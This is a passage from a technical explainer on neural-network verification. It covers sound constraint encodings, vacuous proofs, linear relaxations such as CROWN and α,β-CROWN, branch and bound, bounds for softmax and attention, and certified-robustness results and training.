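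On this box, checking the soundness theorem reveals the mistake if the encoding contains only the equations for the bounds, but not if it also requires l(z2) ≤ u(z2). With only the equations, l(z2) = 1 and u(z2) = −1 satisfy the encoding. The theorem would then require 1 ≤ z2 ≤ −1, which a solver refutes with any input, such as x = (0, 0). A programmer might add l(z2) ≤ u(z2) as a safeguard, since every nonempty interval satisfies it. But then no l and u satisfy the encoding. The theorem concerns "every l and u that satisfy the encoding", so it is vacuously true, and the solver reports success.

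### Checking that real executions satisfy the encoding

To exclude vacuous proofs, one also has to show that the constraints leave room for what the network really does:

- Some l and u satisfy the encoding, and for every x in the box, the neuron values that the network computes lie between them.

Every real execution satisfies the constraints. Once the soundness theorem is proved for all neurons, the only thing left to prove is that l and u exist, since by the theorem every execution then lies between them. This is easy for the interval encoding. Each row of the table gives a bound as an expression in earlier bounds, so evaluating the rows from top to bottom always produces a solution. The encoding doesn't need l ≤ u as a constraint, because it follows from the theorem that a real value lies between the two bounds.

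Albarghouthi uses this condition to define a sound encoding, in which every execution of the network corresponds to a solution of the formula. With such an encoding, if some input in the box violated the property, its execution would satisfy both the constraints and the negated property, so the query would have a solution. An "unsatisfiable" answer therefore proves that no such input exists.

The bounds have to be the same for all inputs. If they could change with x, the choice l = u = f(x) would always work without limiting the output. Singh and colleagues' definition therefore requires one choice of constants, including the numerical bounds, that works for all neuron values. George and colleagues prove a theorem about interval bounds that applies wherever a node has both a value and bounds, and prove separately that their procedures for running the network and computing the bounds meet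 its premises.

An easy partial test is to remove the negated property from a query and solve the remaining constraints. If they are unsatisfiable, any proof from them is vacuous. Another way to check this, without a solver, is to run the network on one input from the box and substitute the results into the constraints. This also detects an empty box, such as one where a typo put a lower limit above the upper one.

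Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply a related test to theorems that AI systems have translated into Lean. They replace each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the old proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They added the test because of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose Lean version had two incompatible hypotheses. A language model had judged that version faithful after comparing an English rendering of it with the original formula.

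These tests detect only constraints that exclude everything. On the original square, the faulty rule gives 0 ≤ z2 ≤ 0, which is satisfiable because z2 = 0 wherever x1 = x2. If a verifier adds this limit to its query, the solver searches only that diagonal of the square and proves a2 ≤ 0, which is false at (1, −1). Trying one execution therefore reveals the fault only if the constraints exclude that execution.

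### One network or every network

How hard an obligation is for a solver depends on what it treats as unknown:

| Known numbers | Unknowns | Arithmetic for an affine map | What "unsatisfiable" proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights and input bounds | neuron values | linear | the bounds for this neuron on this box |
| weights | neuron values and bounds | linear | the rule for this neuron on every box |
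| none | neuron values, bounds and weights | non-linear | the rule for every affine neuron with this many inputs |

For a network with known weights, all the obligations are in linear arithmetic, with cases for the ReLUs and maxima. A single query could encode the whole theorem without induction, but the number of cases can then double with every ReLU. Local obligations handle the ReLUs separately, and each obligation has at most 16 cases. Since a ReLU has no weights, the ReLU query above covers every ReLU in every network.

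Leaving the bounds unknown makes the check stronger and adds little work. With x1 fixed at 0 and the extra constraint l(z2) ≤ u(z2), the query for the faulty rule was vacuous. If the solver can choose the box, it can pick the original square, where the faulty bounds are both 0 and so satisfy this constraint. It can then return (1, −1) as before.

Checking a bound rule with fixed weights doesn't show that the rule is sound for other networks. For example, a rule that never swaps the lower and upper input bounds passes for every affine map whose weights are all non-negative, and fails only when a weight is negative. Every newly trained network therefore needs a new check, unless somebody proves the rule for all weights.

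In that general proof, unknown weights multiply unknown values and bounds, so the query is in non-linear real arithmetic. The hand proof avoids most of the extra difficulty by considering positive and negative weights separately. It also covers sums of any length, whereas a solver query has to fix the number of inputs or at least set a maximum. ProveSound, the tool that Singh and colleagues built for such proofs, does the latter.

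## How can the constraints be made tighter without becoming wrong?

Interval bounds allow y = 4 in the example network because they ignore the relations between neurons. A tighter encoding keeps some of those relations, usually as linear inequalities. It is sound as long as every inequality holds for all the values the network can produce.

### The triangle relaxation

A linear relaxation replaces a non-linear function by linear inequalities that its graph satisfies. For a ReLU whose pre-activation z lies between a negative l and a positive u, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three:

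- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The points (z, a) that satisfy all three fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The first two inequalities are true because a is the larger of 0 and z. The third describes the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and its proof has two cases:

- If z ≤ 0, then a = 0. The right-hand side is at least 0, because u and u − l are positive and z ≥ l.
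- If z > 0, then a = z. Subtracting z from the right-hand side leaves −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

Linear inequalities describe a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so no linear inequalities between z and a alone can be tighter. The ReLU is called stable if l and u have the same sign, and unstable otherwise. A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, since a always equals z or always equals 0.

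In the example network, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1 for each neuron. Adding the two lines gives

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation gives a tighter bound than the interval bound of 4 because it keeps z1 and z2 in the formula, which lets x2 cancel. It still allows y = 3 at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangle allows each activation to be 1.5.

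Ehlers also uses the relaxation to improve l and u. A linear programming solver minimises and maximises each neuron's value under all the constraints, and the new limits give narrower triangles. The procedure can be repeated. The constraints include the negated property, so the new limits only have to hold for counterexamples and can be tighter. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need y > 2.5, and y ≤ x1 + 2 then forces x1 > 0.5. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both pre-activations exceed −0.5. With l = −0.5, the upper line becomes a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, so y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This contradicts y > 2.5, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

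The limit z1 > −0.5 applies only to counterexamples to y ≤ 2.5. Other inputs can violate it, such as the corner (−1, −1), where z1 = −2. A verifier that reused the limit for another property would therefore be unsound.

### Bounds kept as expressions in earlier neurons

Solving two linear programs for every neuron is slow in a large network. DeepPoly and CROWN, which are essentially the same analysis, avoid the solver. As Singh and colleagues describe it, DeepPoly stores the numeric bounds l and u for each neuron, along with a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier neurons. For an affine map, both expressions are the map itself. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the top edge of the triangle and the lower one can be 0.

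Back-substitution turns these expressions into a number. For the upper bound on y it runs as follows:

1. Start from y = a1 + a2.
2. Replace each activation by its upper expression: y ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its affine map: y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Only inputs are left, so replace x1 by its upper limit: y ≤ 3.

Stopping early makes the bound less precise. If the verifier substituted the number 2 for z1 and z2 at step 3, it would get y ≤ 4 again.

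Here every coefficient is positive. When a neuron has a negative coefficient in an upper bound, back-substitution replaces the neuron with its lower-bound expression, for the same reason that the interval rule swaps l and u. Each replacement uses an inequality that holds for every execution of the network, so the final bound does too.

The upper line of a ReLU depends on the lower and upper bounds, l and u, of its pre-activation, so the verifier first runs back-substitution for each pre-activation as if it were an output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) and found that it takes on the order of m²n³ steps for m layers of n neurons. They handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

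CROWN also covers smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where the function curves downwards, the straight line joining its end points on the input interval lies below it and any tangent lies above it; where it curves upwards, the reverse is true. If the interval contains 0, CROWN uses lines that each pass through one end point and are tangent to the curve on the other side of 0.

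### Why the lower slope is free

The triangle has two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but back-substitution can insert only one expression. It may use a ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. If z is positive, then αz ≤ z = a, and if z is negative or zero, then αz ≤ 0 = a. Slopes outside this range are unsound because the bound fails for positive z when α > 1 and for negative z when α < 0.

The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. If both neurons in the example network use the same slope α, then y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1, whose smallest value over the box is −2α. Slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore give lower bounds of 0, −1 and −2. All three are sound because y is never negative, but only the bound of 0 is exact.

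Zhang and colleagues give the lower line slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, u and |l| are both 2, so the slope is 1 and the resulting bound is −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. A small area at each neuron doesn't guarantee a tight bound at the output. On larger networks, however, the rule certified robustness to changes up to 26 percent larger than those certified by an older method, whose lower line always had the same slope as the upper one.

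Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, let an optimiser choose the slopes, a method now called α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the lower expression that back-substitution produces, the verifier looks for

max over α of (min over x in the box of L(x, α)).

The optimiser follows the gradient for a few steps and moves any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the result needs no proof about the optimiser and is sound even if the optimiser stops early or settles on poor slopes.

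The lower slope α can also affect an upper bound. If the example network's output were a1 − a2, back-substitution would give a1 − a2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − α·z2. Setting α to 0 gives the exact upper bound, 2, while setting it to 1 gives a looser bound of 3. Different slopes suit the upper and lower bounds, so a verifier can optimise α separately for each.

If the bounds l and u on every pre-activation are fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program built from the triangles. Xu and colleagues can get a tighter bound than that program because they also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u.

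### From the triangle to an exact encoding

The exact mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, shown earlier for bounds of −2 and 2, has this form for any l < 0 < u, with d equal to 0 or 1:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·d
- a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Requiring d to be either 0 or 1 gives the exact maximum of y, which is 2. The triangle allows y = 3 at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1. There, d = 0 would require a = 0, which contradicts a ≥ z, so d = 1 and a = 1 for both neurons.

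Tjeng and colleagues note that the encoding becomes the triangle if d may take any value between 0 and 1. The second line then becomes d ≥ a/u, and the third becomes 1 − d ≥ (a − z)/(−l). Adding these inequalities gives a/u + (a − z)/(−l) ≤ 1, which rearranges to a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The impossible activations of 1.5 at (1, 0) correspond to d = 0.75.

Both methods still depend on sound values of l and u. If a bug records 0.5 as the upper bound on both z1 and z2, the mixed-integer solver reports y ≤ 1 as proven and back-substitution gives y ≤ 1.2, but both bounds are false. Using an exact solver doesn't prevent this error, because its result is exact only for the constraints it is given.

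Computing these bounds in stages saves time. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for the ReLUs that might still be unstable. On a digit classifier, this cut the average time for computing the bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image. In a colour-photograph classifier trained for robustness, an average of only about 1,900 of the 107,496 ReLUs remained unstable and needed a 0-or-1 variable.

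### Splitting cases until the bounds suffice

Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole query. If that bound is too loose, the verifier splits on an unstable ReLU, bounds each of the two cases and splits again where necessary. The procedure is sound if the bounds are, because the cases together cover every input. A mixed-integer solver works in a similar way, computing its bounds with a linear program and splitting on the 0-or-1 variables.

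For the property y ≤ 2.5 in the example network, the search looks like this:

| Case | Upper expression for y | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | z2/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | z1 | 2 | proved |

The first split settles one case but leaves the overall upper bound at 3. After the second split, every remaining case has an upper bound of 2, which also proves the stronger property y ≤ 2. The verifier needed three final cases instead of four, and the saving can be very large in bigger networks. The finished tree of cases can also serve as the outline of a proof for a separate program to check.

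A verifier can split the input box instead. Cutting the example's box at x2 = 0 and recomputing the triangles on each half lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3. This works well with a few inputs, but an image has thousands of them, and halving the range of one pixel changes little. Xu and colleagues therefore split on ReLUs.

Back-substitution has a weakness inside a case: its last step optimises over the whole box, although the case covers only part of it. Consider the lower bound on y when both ReLUs are active. Then y = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2 on the box, but the case also requires z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. For any non-negative numbers β1 and β2, these conditions imply

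y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2.

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact bound. Every non-negative choice of the β values is sound, so the verifier can optimise them in the same way as the slopes, as β-CROWN does.

A case can also be empty, because some combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. Xu and colleagues found that plain back-substitution can miss empty cases. It then keeps returning bounds that are too loose for them, even after every ReLU has been split, so the search is sound but not complete. They restored completeness by using a linear programming solver to check for empty cases where necessary. Their verifier was still about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programming throughout, mainly because a graphics processor can run back-substitution on many cases at once.

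α,β-CROWN, the competition winner in 2026, grew out of this work. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), it already combined adjustable slopes, the β terms, branch and bound and cutting planes four years earlier. A cutting plane is an additional linear inequality that removes impossible points from a relaxation without removing any real ones.

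### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

Splitting still matters because better relaxations of single activation functions seem unable to close the gap by themselves. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) solved the tightest relaxation of this kind, which for ReLU is the triangle, on classifiers of digits and photographs. This took more than 22 years of processor time. For the smallest change to an image that alters its label, the relaxation gave lower bounds only slightly better than those from a faster method. The changes that an attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the relaxation's bounds. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, but the relaxation also closed little of the gap where an exact solver supplied the true answer.

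In the example network, the triangle relates a1 only to the sum z1 = x1 + x2 and does not use the separate limits on x1 and x2. Because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, both 0 and x1 + x2 are at most 1 + x2, so a1 ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these two inequalities gives the exact bound, y ≤ 2, without case splitting. The triangle's line for a1 is the average of a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2, and this averaging loses precision.

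Each of these inequalities still concerns a single ReLU, but it refers to the neuron's inputs separately instead of only to their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses such inequalities to get past the limit that Salman and colleagues identified. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, so solvers add only those that help. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) derives them for exact solving. On smaller digit-classification problems, adding them as needed made solving seven times faster than using a commercial solver's own cutting planes.

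Another approach constrains several neurons jointly. In the example network, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so (z1, z2) always lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Bounding z1 and z2 separately allows the whole square around the diamond. Every point in the diamond satisfies |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, so a1 + a2 ≤ 2, and this inequality again gives the exact bound on y.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes such joint inequalities automatically, and one of its examples is this diamond with a corner cut off. The method divides the region by the signs of the pre-activations, so that every ReLU is linear within each part. It works out the outputs for each part, then finds inequalities that hold for all the parts together. Computing the tightest inequalities for a whole layer would take far too long, so PRIMA uses overlapping groups, typically of three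 to five neurons, and computes approximate results within each group. It verified robustness for up to 14 percent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34 percent more on tanh networks.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, with all its neurons treated jointly, cannot give exact bounds for some networks. In their example, the first layers can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from the output pair (u1, u2). This sum is at least 1 for every pair that occurs, but it is 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

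Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together doesn't always remove the error, because Mao and colleagues can separate the relevant layers by inserting extra ones that pass their input on unchanged. Splitting the problem into cases makes the layer-by-layer relaxation exact if every case is small enough that the values at each layer form a convex set. Mao and colleagues prove that if branch and bound stops as soon as this condition holds, it never needs more cases with this relaxation than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But bounding each case also takes much more computation, so the verifier isn't necessarily faster.

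### Bound propagators in 2026

Most current verifiers still use single-neuron bounds, because they are fast enough to recompute for thousands of cases. The most widely used implementation of α-CROWN is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ implementation, which is easier to build into verifiers written in other languages. Luna starts with interval bounds, uses back-substitution to tighten the bounds of the unstable neurons, and then optimises the slopes.

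Luna optimises only the output bound, so an optimisation step may loosen the bounds on some hidden neuron, which can make more ReLUs unstable later. To prevent this, it compares each new intermediate bound with the best one so far and keeps the tighter, which is safe because both are sound.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 problem sets from the 2025 verification competition. On ordinary processors with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 bound computations and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's bounds were tighter on average for five sets, equal for four, and wider by less than 0.3 percent for the other two. With a graphics processor, both tools finished every computation, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. The tests computed bounds without case splitting, so they don't show how many more properties a complete verifier would prove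 if it used Luna.

### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns a list of scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of score i is

pi = exp(si) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)).

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. A verifier can often omit this step because softmax never changes which score is largest. But transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also use softmax inside their attention layers, where the verifier can't omit it.

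An interval rule for softmax is easy to derive because the weight pi rises with si and falls as any other score rises. The lower bound on pi therefore uses the lower bound on si and the upper bounds on all the other scores, and the upper bound on pi uses the upper bound on si and the lower bounds on the others. If there are only two scores and both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

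These intervals are exact for each weight separately, but they don't capture that the weights add up to 1. An attention layer uses the weights to average a set of values. If there are two values, both equal to 1, the average is always 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0.54 to 1.46. Adding the linear constraint p1 + p2 = 1 restores the exact answer.

Usually the values depend on the input as well, so the layer multiplies two varying quantities. The scores come from such products too. A product is not linear, but it has a linear relaxation. Suppose p lies between lp and up, and v lies between lv and uv. Then (p − lp)(v − lv) and (up − p)(v − lv) are both at least 0, and multiplying them out gives

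- p·v ≥ lp·v + lv·p − lp·lv
- p·v ≤ up·v + lv·p − up·lv

The other ends of the intervals give two more inequalities of the same kind. Back-substitution can use all four the same way it uses the lines that bound a ReLU, but they can be loose. If p and v both lie in [0, 1] and both equal 0.5, the four inequalities allow any product from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25.

Case splitting helps less with attention than with ReLUs. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but the exponentials and products in attention stay non-linear on every smaller range, so splitting tightens the relaxation without ever making it exact. Software support also varies. By 2022, auto_LiRPA handled transformers, but LeCates and Wu do not include softmax in the operations they list for Luna.

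## What can a loose but sound bound prove about robustness?

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. It is locally robust at an input if it picks the same class everywhere in a small region around that input. The region is usually a box of radius ε, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original's by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 2. A photograph has 3,072 such values, so its box can contain 5^3072 different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

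### From scores to margins

The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. The classifier keeps the correct label on the whole box exactly when every margin stays positive there. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the verifier can bound each separately.

A margin is a difference between two scores, and so an affine function of them, which a verifier can bound with the rule it already uses for affine layers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a final affine layer that computes the margins and verify the extended network. The layer before it is usually affine too, so the verifier can merge the two, as Gowal and colleagues do. Each rival class's row in the merged weight matrix is the correct class's original row minus the rival's original row. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*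 computes its interval bounds in this form.

In the earlier example with the scores a1 + a2 and a1, separate intervals gave a margin of at least −2, because they allow a1 to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other. The merged margin is a2, which is at least 0.

The same comparison works for any pair of weights. Suppose an activation has radius r and weights w and v in the two scores. It adds (|w| + |v|)·r to the margin's radius when the verifier bounds the scores separately, but only |w − v|·r after merging. Merging therefore never loosens the bound, and tightens it whenever w and v have the same sign.

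A lower bound of exactly 0 allows a tie, which occurs here when a2 = 0. Szász and colleagues count ties as safe, but work on image classifiers usually requires a positive margin. If the correct class had a bias of 0.1, the merged bound would be 0.1 and certify the input, while the separate bounds would give −1.9.

### Positive and negative bounds

A sound lower bound never exceeds the true minimum of the margin. A positive bound therefore proves that the true minimum is positive, however loose the bound is, but a negative bound leaves the sign of the true minimum undetermined.

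For example, let the correct class have a fixed score c and let the rival's score be y, the output of the example network. The margin is c − y, so its lower bound is c minus the upper bound on y:

| Fixed score c | Intervals (y ≤ 4) | Linear relaxation (y ≤ 3) | Exact encoding (y ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

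The classifier is robust for the scores 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Intervals certify only the first, the linear relaxation certifies the first two, and the exact encoding certifies all three. For the score 1.5, the label does change, for instance at (1, 0), where y = 2. Intervals give a negative bound for 1.5 but also for 3.5 and 2.5, so a negative bound doesn't show whether the label can change. The size of a negative bound doesn't show this either, because multiplying every score by ten turns −0.5 into −5 without changing any label.

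A verifier normally needs an actual input with a different label to refute robustness. A negative upper bound on a margin would also refute it, since the rival class would then have the higher score everywhere in the box.

A loose bound can still certify a smaller box. With c = 2.5, the label holds for every radius below 1.25, but interval bounds certify it only for radii below 0.625. These are the same limits as for the earlier property y ≤ 2.5. The linear relaxation gives y ≤ 3r on a box of radius r, so it certifies every radius below about 0.83.

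### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise many such verdicts in one number. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the correct label holds throughout the box. Clean accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly when nobody alters them. Accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly and for which an attack finds no other label in the box. Attacks can miss failures and verifiers can miss proofs, so

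certified accuracy ≤ share truly robust ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the share of inputs that remain undecided.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measure all of these in one procedure. They set aside the images that the network misclassifies and run AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on the rest. Where the attack fails, they try interval bounds, back-substitution, optimised slopes, and branch and bound, in that order, stopping at the first method that succeeds. Each image gets at most 1,000 seconds. For their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, the network misclassified 20.79 percent of the images and the attack changed the label of another 10.82 percent. The verifier certified 65.08 percent, which left 3.31 percent undecided.

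The table gives results in percent. The first four rows come from Melis and colleagues and the last from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*:

| Test images | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
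| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 classes) | 1/255 | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 4.23 |

All five results use versions of a seven-layer network called CNN7. The Tiny ImageNet version has about 820,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights, based on the layer sizes in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022).

The undecided column shows the most that a better verifier could add to certified accuracy on these networks. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is 0.85 points, so any larger improvement requires a different network.

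These figures depend heavily on how researchers tune the training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned older methods and reached 30.67 percent certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, with 39.75 percent clean accuracy. The certified accuracy is about 2.5 points higher than in the table, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found that plain interval training was still competitive with its successors and concluded that progress at larger radii had stalled.

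Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the test images, which inflates the scores. They did so in their own main comparison to match earlier work. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse.

### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

Verifiers can certify the networks in the table because developers trained those networks for certification. Melis and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 with one of the same design that other researchers had trained only to resist attacks. The attack-trained network was more accurate on both clean images (88.67 percent) and attacked ones (72.41 percent), but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that only 1.2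 percent of the first 500 images could be certified for a similar network. Most of the images that survive the attack may well be robust, but verifiers can't prove it in a reasonable time.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network does badly. Training against attacks uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can be lower than the true worst loss in the box. Certified training starts from the interval lower bounds on the margins, m1, m2 and so on, and uses

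log(1 + exp(−m1) + exp(−m2) + …).

The loss computed from the interval bound is never below the true worst loss. In the example with c = 3.5, the interval bound of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97, while the true minimum margin of 1.5 would give 0.20. Training can reduce the excess by finding weights that give tighter interval bounds.

Such weights can exist without any change in the function that the network computes. Two small networks both limit a number x to the range from 0 to 1:

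- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
- 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, interval bounds on the subtraction give [−1, 2], because x appears twice and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. The nested version uses x only once, and its interval bounds are exactly [0, 1].

Larger networks lose clean accuracy when they are trained to have tight bounds. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks with many published methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 91.27 percent clean accuracy, while interval training at a perturbation radius of 2/255 reached 67.49 percent clean accuracy and 55.99 percent certified accuracy.

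Newer methods recover part of this loss by training on a fixed weighted sum of the attack loss and the interval loss. The sum need not be an upper bound on the worst loss, but no certificate depends on it, because the verifier examines the finished network. In Melis and colleagues' version, the interval loss has a weight of 1 percent at 2/255 and 50 percent at 8/255. The rest of the loss trains the network to match, on attacked images, the attack-trained network's outputs on the originals. Clean accuracy is still 12 points below ordinary training at 2/255 and 38 points below at 8/255. When they lowered the interval weight on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

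Training with tighter relaxations usually produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues report that researchers attribute this to the loss, which becomes less smooth and can jump when the weights change slightly. This helps explain why developers train with intervals even when they verify with tighter bounds.

### What interval-verifiable networks can compute

The lost accuracy might come from a failure of training or from a limit on the functions that interval-verifiable networks can compute. Some theoretical results support each explanation.

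Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a box, and their interval bounds can approximate the function's true range, both as closely as desired. So for any finite set of labelled boxes that don't touch, some network labels them all correctly and interval bounds can prove it. The theorem doesn't give a practical way to train such a network, and converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

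*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval analysis has a limit even for three points on a line. In its example, the points have neighbourhoods [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can label the inside of every neighbourhood correctly. But interval analysis cannot prove this for every closed interval inside the neighbourhoods, whatever the shape of the ReLU network. The two theorems are compatible because an approximation may be slightly wrong in the gaps between separate boxes, and these neighbourhoods touch, leaving no gaps.

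For networks with one hidden layer, the limit holds even when there are gaps between the neighbourhoods. Suppose consecutive points are 2 apart, their labels alternate and each has a neighbourhood of radius 0.5. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis cannot verify any one-hidden-layer network on nine or more such points.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies when bounds can be exact rather than just close, starting with continuous piecewise linear functions of one input. If such a function never switches between rising and falling, some network computes it with exact interval bounds, as in the nested example above. Not every convex function has such a network. The usual network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has interval bounds of [0, 2] for inputs from −1 to 1, but its true range is [0, 1]. Relaxations that treat several neurons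 jointly can be exact for every continuous piecewise linear function of one input.

Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The theorem can explain only part of this gap, since practical networks have many layers and the version for deep networks needs neighbourhoods that touch. SortNet provides better evidence that the current approach is limited at large radii. It is a network without ReLUs, built so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, it reached 40.39 percent certified accuracy, against 35.84 percent for the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

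### One input, one box, one property

A certified accuracy of 65 percent applies only to the test images on which it was measured, so a new photograph needs its own verification run. The new photograph also comes without a correct label, so the verifier can prove only that the network's label stays the same throughout the box, and that label may be wrong.

A certificate for 2/255 doesn't cover a change of 3/255 to even a single colour value. It also covers only the stated property, so if that property is the label, the scores may still change a great deal as long as the same class has the highest score. The proof is normally about the network as a function on real numbers, but Szász and colleagues show that the program people run can behave differently.

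### Objections to small boxes

Critics can object that small boxes exclude the threats that matter. An attacker can fool a road-sign classifier by putting a sticker on the sign, and a camera may photograph the sign at an angle or in the rain. Each of these changes some pixels by far more than 2/255.

The objection is right about what a pixel certificate covers, but a box doesn't have to describe pixel noise. In the collision-avoidance networks, the inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds, so a box can describe exactly the situations that engineers care about. The same method works for rotations. If a picture may turn by up to two degrees, a verifier can compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes and check the network on the resulting box. The proof is sound because the box contains every rotated image, but it is harder because the box also contains many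 images that no rotation produces. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* trains networks for such guarantees, including one network for a driving task.

Robustness within a small pixel box is also a useful minimum requirement, since a classifier that gives a different answer after an invisible change is unlikely to be reliable under larger ones. But meeting this requirement is weak evidence of wider robustness. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of change.

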